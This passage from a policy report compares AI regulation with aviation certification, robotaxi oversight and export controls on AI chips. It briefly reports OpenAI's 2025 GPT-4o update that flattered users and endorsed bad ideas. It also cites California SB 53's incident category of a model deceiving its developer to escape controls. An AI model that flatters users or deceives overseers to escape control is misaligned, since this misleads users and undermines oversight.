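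California enacted two narrower measures in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the first, under which a state agency will write criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons including conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to use these organisations, and those that do may pay them at market rates. Early drafts would have given a certified developer a defence against lawsuits, and a later draft would have created a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence, so a company can't get that protection by paying a lenient verifier.

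The companion law sets rules for the auditors themselves. From 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling audits of AI companies' compliance with state law must first register. Auditors may not assess their own work, and staff who recently held a relevant job at the client must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but lawmakers weakened this rule to apply only during the audit. An auditor hoping to join a developer could therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

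The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require the biggest developers to hire their own examiner, a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge both whether the developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it, which would cover the gap in the Illinois audit. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft before officials saw it.

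The bill also comes closest to Gujarat's back-checks. The department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the wording lets it use any licensed verifier. But it would not have to order any, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew that someone would repeat a fifth of their readings. Another provision would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed. Few firms would accept the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them, though the protection also removes a reason to be careful. The bill was still in a House committee in mid-September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its sponsor hoped for a November hearing.

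Fathom, an advocacy group, supports the bill partly because competing verifiers could improve their methods and the government could revoke the licences of any that did poor work. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) also lists the group as the source of SB 813. Competition may well produce better tests, but in Gujarat auditors competed for clients who wanted a clean report, which drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Revoking licences would counter this only if the government regularly found bad audits, which would require repeating some audits.

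The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these laws. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Its promises include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could presumably choose, pay and replace its auditor without breaking any law.

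| Arrangement | Who picks the examiner | Who pays | Who checks the examiner's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's unit, since 2022 | Boeing, with FAA approval of each new member | Boeing | FAA |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Regulator, rarely in practice |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No required repeat; the state receives a redacted report |
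| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer | State can remove an auditor; no required repeat |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Commerce Department can order a repeat |
| White House accord | Company, presumably | Company, presumably | Nobody with legal power |

All of the AI arrangements leave the choice of auditor to the developer. A legislature could fix this without hiring many inspectors. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign a qualified auditor with no conflicts of interest from a list, and another team would repeat a random sample of the tests. Developers would object to showing their secrets to a firm they had not chosen, but the Illinois rules on confidentiality and review at the company's premises would partly address this. For the most dangerous capabilities, the regulator should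 also set the hazard rating itself, or at least check the reasoning behind it, as the FAA now must for some new aircraft systems.

### Whether licensing protects the largest developers

When Amodei called for binding rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. In October 2023, five months after Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture". Meta had an interest too, since it was publishing its models' weights and strict licensing could have prevented that.

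Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. For example, between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares, received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and granted none. The board could refuse an airline because it thought the market had enough of them, but the FAA cannot refuse a safety certificate for that reason.

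Even neutral safety rules can favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same for everyone. If an audit and the work around it cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on this, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main burden in drug regulation is the testing companies must do beforehand, rather than the regulator's decision. They also suspect that approval regulation may work only in an industry with few firms, because officials need to know who is developing what. A regulator might then find concentration convenient and have little reason to welcome newcomers.

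The usual reply is that the proposals exempt small companies. Illinois's $500 million threshold and Anthropic's similar one leave out nearly all start-ups, and a firm that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit. This reply is good for audits but less convincing for full licensing, where a delay of several months could ruin a new developer but only inconvenience an established one. Licensing would also be hardest on companies that publish their weights, because they can't correct a model after release.

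Regulatory capture alone does not explain the large developers' lobbying. OpenAI called for licensing in Washington in 2023 while lobbying in Brussels to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, as Time reported that June. Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules. Support for audits is also broader than the charge of capture implies. Saxena quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, who says that both large developers and safety advocates favour them. This could mean that audits are a sensible idea, or that the audits being offered are too mild for anyone to object to. The weaknesses in the Illinois law give some support to the second explanation.

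A rule can be judged by whether officials can refuse a product for reasons other than safety, whether the costs rise with a company's size, and who writes the standards. These questions are more useful than asking about companies' motives, which are hard to prove and don't show whether the rule is good. California is taking a risk with who writes its standards, because the working groups under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies. The groups must also include AI safety experts, but large developers can spare more people for years of committee meetings.

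### How many experts a regulator needs

Even if private auditors do most of the auditing, government must have staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service had more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff in 2019, but they did not see the full danger in MCAS. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI Office had about 125 employees, including lawyers and policy officials.

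The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had much less money than either the FAA or the British institute. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would give the centre $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year. That would support 250 experts if each cost $400,000 a year in salary, equipment and computing.

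That would be a fifth of the FAA's certification staff, but the FAA oversees thousands of designs, from airliners to propellers, while perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models. A shortage of people with the right experience may be the more serious problem, because most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 and AI companies pay leading researchers many times that. The British institute has shown that a government can recruit capable testers, in part by paying more than the normal civil service scale. Even so, a team that needed five months to build the Zero Energy network could not examine every release in depth. It could repeat a sample of other people's tests and review the hazard ratings behind them.

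## Supervising systems after approval

A regulator with too few experts to examine every release will approve some faulty products. Aviation regulators expect this, and rely on finding faults once aircraft are in service and requiring owners to fix them. Regulators of AI and robots could copy several of their methods, but only where somebody can still access the product.

### How aviation learns about faults

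Part 21 (eCFR) lists 13 kinds of problem that manufacturers must report, including brake failures and toxic gas in the cabin. They must also report a defect in a product that has left the factory if it could cause one of these problems, even if it hasn't yet. They have 24 hours to report, but that period starts only when they determine that a problem or defect is reportable, so a slow investigation delays the report.

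Pilots and mechanics know about mistakes that manufacturers never hear of. In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA gives up some punishments in return for hearing about mistakes it would otherwise miss. It may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents (FAA, 2021). If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension under conditions listed in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*. The violation must have been inadvertent and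 involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The person must have had no violations in the previous five years and have reported to NASA within ten days.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, so it can blame the FAA as well as the manufacturer. It can only recommend changes, but the FAA can make them compulsory through airworthiness directives.

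Most FAA directives take months, though the agency can act within a day in an emergency. In December 2025, Boeing warned that some 737 MAX seats might not be properly locked to the floor. In July 2026, the FAA proposed inspections of 453 aircraft, according to AirInsight (2026). Air Data News reported that the agency took public comments until September without grounding any of the aircraft.

### The door plug on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

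On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at about 14,830 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening for an exit that some airlines don't need. It left a hole about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high (74 by 150 centimetres). Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

Alaska Airlines chose to ground its 65 aircraft of this type. By the next day it had cleared 18 to fly because they had recently had thorough inspections, according to the airline's statement on Flightradar24. The FAA then issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 aircraft, including those 18. The directive, published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), barred each aircraft from flying until its operator had inspected it and made any necessary repairs, except for special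 flights with the cabin unpressurised. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period because of the danger to passengers.

Agreeing on the inspection took longer. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that the agency announced an approved method on 8 January, but by the next day Boeing was revising its instructions after feedback. On 12 January the FAA asked for data from inspections of 40 aircraft before it would approve the new version, which it did on 24 January. Mechanics had to check the plugs, bolts, guide tracks and fittings on each aircraft, and retighten the fasteners. Alaska resumed flights with the type on 26 January, three weeks after the accident, and United resumed them the next day.

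The NTSB took until June 2025 to establish the cause. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could make a repair, and someone closed it without replacing four bolts. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout, Michigan Public (2025) reported, and investigators never identified who had left them out. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector checked the work. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* blames Boeing's training and supervision, as well as the FAA, whose audits had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with the same process. Eleven of the 19 new recommendations were for the FAA.

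The grounding dealt with aircraft already in service, but fixing the factory took much longer. The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025, and approved an increase to 47 in May 2026 (AviationPros, *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*). Boeing also paid a $3.1 million fine for these and other violations, the most the FAA could impose (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). That is a small fraction of the price of one airliner, so the production limit was almost certainly the stronger penalty. The grounding also hurt airlines, and United expected it to cause a loss for the quarter (Fortune, 2024).

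This fault was fairly easy to correct because the FAA knew who owned every aircraft, a mechanic could check each one for missing bolts in four to eight hours, and the original design was sound. When an AI model misbehaves, nobody can find the cause with a similarly simple inspection.

### When a change needs new approval

eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* allows minor changes to an aircraft's design to be approved under a method acceptable to the FAA before the manufacturer sends the agency any data. For a major change, the manufacturer must provide the data and show that the change and everything it affects meet the requirements.

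The changed aircraft may also have to meet newer safety standards than the original did. This depends largely on whether the FAA considers the change significant. The FAA must judge the change together with all relevant earlier ones. A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

Both principles would be useful for software that changes often. If each update raised a robot's rate of dangerous mistakes by 2%, too little for anyone to notice, the rate after 50 updates would be about 2.7 times the original (1.02^50). Under the test of assumptions, if a regulator had approved a household robot on the understanding that it would never use a stove, an update that taught it to cook would need a new review, however little code had changed.

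The size of an update is a poor guide to its effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly by giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

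Reviewing every update would give a regulator a chance to catch such a mistake. But if a developer updated its product weekly and each review took 30 days, about four updates would always be waiting, including any security fixes. The FCC faced this problem when its rules on foreign robots threatened to block patches.

Reviewing only major changes would be faster, but someone would have to decide which changes are major. Engineers can often calculate how a change to an aircraft part will affect its weight or strength, whereas an AI developer may not know how retraining has affected a model until after testing it. The rule would therefore need triggers that officials can check in advance, such as access to new tools, permission to act without human confirmation, or weaker safeguards.

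A regulator could also approve the developer's process for making changes. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices, under a law Congress passed in 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, changes within it need no new application. Cars in the EU and Japan fall under a similar rule, UN Regulation 156. An authority certifies the manufacturer's update process for up to three years, and the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. But the company decides whether a change falls within the plan, and it may be wrong, as Boeing was about MCAS.

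The best arrangement is probably to allow some changes under an approved plan and require review before others. A humanoid's developer could update the software that controls walking under the plan, provided that a separate safety controller still limited speed and force. Any change to that controller or its limits would need the regulator's consent. An AI model's developer could do routine retraining under the plan, with officials repeating a sample of the tests, but would have to wait for review before adding new tools or weakening safeguards. Developers should release urgent security fixes immediately, and the regulator could review them afterwards.

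### How California suspended Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that the day after the crash, Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found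 that staff had tried to play all of it, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software on 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay federal penalties of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 for a false one. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The suspension was probably not the only reason for that decision, but it hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

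The DMV had already used a milder measure in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed. A regulator that can limit the number of vehicles, their speed or where they operate can respond to early warnings without closing a business. The regulator also needs evidence that the company doesn't control. After an air crash, the NTSB takes charge of the flight recorders, whereas the DMV had to rely on Cruise to show it a video. Robots should have a similar recorder that investigators can read themselves.

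### Robotaxi recalls and permits since 2025

Federal law requires a robotaxi company that finds a safety defect to recall the vehicles, but the repair is usually a software update. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 cars that might hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It had installed the fix throughout its fleet months earlier, so the recall mainly put the defect on the public record. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, paused driverless operations after a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 and then recalled 270 vehicles because they could mispredict the movements of other cars. In December it recalled 332 that sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions.

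Waymo's recall over cars passing stopped school buses, also in December 2025, is a better test of whether a software fix works. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that at least five Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses after the company updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. Federal safety regulators opened another that month, after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

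In the door-plug case, by contrast, aircraft stayed on the ground until the FAA had data on the proposed inspection and each aircraft had passed that inspection. Owners can normally keep driving a recalled vehicle. Grounding every Waymo car would also have removed a service with a low injury rate, so banning the cars near schools at certain hours would have been more proportionate.

Permits have mostly expanded. In November 2025 California's DMV approved a much larger operating area for Waymo. Texas had imposed few conditions on driverless cars, but a 2025 law requires commercial operators to obtain state authorisation, which the Texas motor vehicle department can suspend or cancel.

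### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice suggests specific deadlines.

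| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Part 21, aircraft | Listed failures, and defects that could cause them | 24 hours after the manufacturer determines there is one |
| US consumer product law, household robots | Defects that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours after obtaining the information |
| US federal crash-reporting order, robotaxis | Crashes that meet set criteria | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for many others |
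| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The difference in what counts as an incident matters more than the deadlines. SB 53 covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The broadest category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases such a risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and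 might not have qualified. An aircraft manufacturer must report a dangerous defect even if it has not hurt anyone.

SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they warn about catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't waive penalties for someone who reports an honest mistake. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. Secrecy may encourage frankness and keep attack methods from spreading. But other developers, like the TWA crew in 1974, need technical details quickly to avoid repeating a failure. A confidential system like NASA's could provide them without naming the company. The United States also has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI, with legal power to obtain a developer's logs and publish its findings.

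### What withdrawing approval can achieve

Withdrawing approval is most effective for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can switch off access for all customers within hours, return to an earlier version or disable one dangerous feature. An order to stop using the model would have to cover the developer's employees and cloud partners as well as the public, and it couldn't stop someone from running a stolen copy.

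Customers may also resist the withdrawal of a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A hospital or power company that depended on a model would have stronger reasons to object, so the regulator should require a tested fallback before approving one.

Once a model's weights are public, a regulator can order the developer and law-abiding websites to stop distributing them, and can bar companies from selling services based on the model, but it can't retrieve the copies people already have. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta had some copies taken down, but others continued to circulate. Approval before release therefore matters much more for models whose weights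 will be available to download.

The maker of a robot that works offline can stop selling it, but the robots already in people's homes will keep working until their owners respond to a recall, and owners often don't. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that only about 6% of recalled products already in consumers' hands were corrected. At that rate, a recall of a million household robots would leave about 940,000 unrepaired.

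Aviation avoids much of this problem because every airliner has a registered owner and legally needs a valid airworthiness certificate to fly. Robot makers could register owners at sale and have each machine check for safety notices when it charges. Robots could also need their authorisation renewed online every month, which would eventually stop any that never connected. But a disabled person may depend on a robot to get out of bed, and a lost internet connection shouldn't leave them stranded. For most faults, an expired authorisation should disable the dangerous function and leave the rest of the robot working.

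## Detecting evasion and black markets

Recalls and monthly renewals only work on people who deal with the regulator. Others get round the rules, in five main ways:

- They forge an approval, as AOG Technics did for its engine parts. A buyer can often expose this by asking the supposed issuer.
- They divert legal goods. A factory sells to a permitted customer, who passes the goods to someone who may not have them. The factory's paperwork may be genuine, so investigators have to find out where the goods are now.
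- They substitute a part that does the same job but falls outside the rule. This is often legal until somebody changes the rule.
- They build the thing at home, which leaves no sale for anyone to inspect.
- They buy from a country that has no such rule. Customs officers can stop a crate at the border, but not a download.

### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys goods for a price P and resells them at a markup. The authorities seize each shipment with probability q, and the smuggler then loses the goods and pays a fine F. Smuggling is profitable on average if:

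(1 − q) × markup > q × (P + F)

If the authorities seize 5% of shipments and the fine equals the value of the goods, the markup must exceed about 10.5% of P. If they seize 20% and the fine is five times the value, the markup must exceed 150% of P.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that smuggled AI chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. With a fine equal to the value of the chips, the authorities would have to seize 20% to 33% of shipments to make the trade unprofitable. With a fine five times the value, 8% to 14% would be enough.

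The markup on smuggled chips is uncertain. It was about 28% and 106% in two cases that Epoch lists, but Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, concluded from press reports that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States. Such a small markup would suggest weak enforcement. When smugglers compete, the markup falls until it barely covers their costs and risks, so a markup of 10% would suggest that they expect to lose fewer than one shipment in 20. Regulators can therefore use black-market prices as a rough measure of how well their enforcement works.

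The formula also assumes that the smuggler pays the fine. A front company costs a few thousand dollars to set up and may own nothing, so the real F can be small even when the law sets a large fine. Prison is harder to avoid if the authorities can arrest the smuggler.

Large networks run a greater risk than the formula implies. At a 5% chance of seizure per shipment, a smuggler who sends 50 has a 92% chance of losing at least one, and investigators may then uncover the others. Epoch similarly points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales. Uncovering past shipments helps authorities punish smugglers but doesn't recover the goods.

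### How many AI chips have reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) guessed in October 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist, writing for the same think tank, estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

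No official count of smuggled chips exists, so researchers built a model from press reports. In one part of the model, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers, though some were probably fake. They estimated that smuggling supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired for AI training in 2024, with a median of 10%.

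Epoch's newer estimate is a cumulative total through the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for doubtful allegations and undiscovered smuggling. Separately, it estimated sales on the Chinese black market. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch's central assumption is 25%, so each chip in a known case represents four smuggled chips. At 80%, it would represent only 1.25. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch based its guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method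 borrows much of its design from Grunewald and Fist, so the broad agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

Customs records offer a separate way to detect smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when they record goods that pass through a third country differently.

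Other published figures differ widely because they measure different things. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* equates this to about 1.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, but notes that SemiAnalysis did not give an exact chip count.

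There is good evidence that smugglers have moved well over 100,000 chips, but the evidence for almost anything more exact is poor. Border enforcement also doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The Commerce Department issued a rule on renting on 16 November 2026, too recently for anyone to know its effect.

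### The server prosecution and Megaspeed

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to a server manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final customer and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that many other servers followed the same route.

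Auditors who came to check the servers allegedly found thousands of non-working replicas instead. One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The manufacturer was not a defendant.

An inspector who counts boxes can't detect this trick reliably, but attestation, the electronic identity check for chips, would expose it.

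In October the Justice Department announced the arrest of a Californian company owner who had allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Taiwanese authorities also accused nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is a less settled case. Epoch cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections accounted for only about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China, but Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none are.

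American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after that, on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

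Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the order cites a significant risk of diversion but does not state that any took place. Huang had long maintained there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He added that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

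A lack of investigators may explain part of the delay. Grunewald and Fist report that the Commerce Department's export enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024, and that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They estimate that smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much to evade the chip controls as the government spends to enforce them. Politics also contributed to the delay. The Korea Times, citing Reuters, reports that the United States held off blacklisting more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

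Since 19 November 2026, exports of high-end chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have needed a licence, with exemptions for American companies' data centres there (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). The licence requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave, which is much easier than finding the chips afterwards.

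Rewards for informants would also help, since insiders have information that inspectors lack. Grunewald and Fist suggest copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. *Certified Safe* calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, where an employee may be the only person able to report that a firm is secretly using an unapproved model.

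### Drugs, guns, centrifuges and drones

Governments have much longer experience of restricting other goods. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied one of the largest successes. In May 1995, American authorities shut down two companies thought to supply more than half of the precursors, or starting chemicals, for the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia compared drug prices, drug purity, and California hospital, treatment and arrest records before and after the closures.

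The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The study had no comparison group, but the changes were so large and sudden that they are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their old levels within 18 months. Producers had found other sources, including medicines under looser legal controls. Every supply restriction has this weakness, because a successful raid raises the markup and gives others a reason to enter the trade. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no substantial fall in violent or property crime, even while the drug was scarce.

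When the law regulates a single part, companies can try to avoid it by selling that part unfinished, as they did with home-built guns in the United States. Federal law treats the frame or receiver, which holds the firing mechanism, as the gun. A licensed maker must put a serial number on it, and a licensed dealer must run a background check on the buyer. Companies began selling almost finished frames, often in kits with the other parts, and argued that these were not yet guns. Police asked the federal firearms bureau to trace about 1,600 suspected home-built guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of the increase is probably due to better reporting.

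In 2022 the bureau extended its rules to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. The Supreme Court upheld this by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch's opinion mentions a first-time user of one such kit who finished a gun in 21 minutes. The court decided only that the rule lawfully covers some kits, so there will be more disputes about how unfinished a part must be to escape it. Trace requests rose to about 27,500 in 2023, but more slowly than before. The rule can do little about someone who prints a frame at home without dealing with a kit company.

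Nuclear technology has much stronger controls, but a smuggling network still evaded them. From the late 1980s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network spread orders among workshops and traders in several countries, some of whom may not have known what they were making. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

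The controls had failed for some 15 years, but not completely. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of an advanced design but had still not received the rotors, which few factories can make. The casings were much easier to buy. Several countries helped break up the network, but Pakistan pardoned Khan and never let foreign investigators question him.

Controls on ordinary electronics have been weakest. The United States and its allies cut off sales of many components to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Later that year Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, took apart Iranian-made drones that Russia had used in Ukraine. It found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories, and 82% of the parts came from American companies. Many of the parts were common components that thousands of distributors sell. Grunewald and Fist cite customs data showing that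 shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022.

Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated in 2025 that the price Russia paid China for export-controlled goods had risen by 87% since 2021, compared with 9% for other buyers. Controls on widely available parts work rather like a tax, raising the price without stopping a government at war from buying them.

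### How chips, robots and model weights compare

Restrictions have worked best where few companies could make the item, buyers had no good substitute, investigators could trace individual units, and other governments cooperated. The table compares the older cases and AI on these four conditions.

| Controlled item | Few makers? | Hard to replace? | Units traceable? | Other states cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
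| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Briefly | No | Poorly | Partly |
| Gun frames | No | No | Only with serial numbers | Matters less, since people build them at home |
| Centrifuge rotors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Many did; Pakistan did not |
| Electronics in Russian drones | No | No | Only as far as the distributor | China does not |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Partly | Yes, if checks are compulsory | Partly |
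| Robot parts | No | No | Rarely | Would need China |
| Published model weights | Few developers, unlimited copies | Partly | No | Would need almost every country |

Of the three, AI chips are the best suited to control. A few companies control production, and each chip can carry its own secret key. In mid-2025 Grunewald and Fist judged the best banned chip to be two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one. That advantage is large, but buyers can compensate by using more of the weaker chips. The main problem is international cooperation. Singapore and Taiwan have arrested suspected smugglers, but selling these chips is legal in China, so smugglers face little further risk once a shipment crosses the border.

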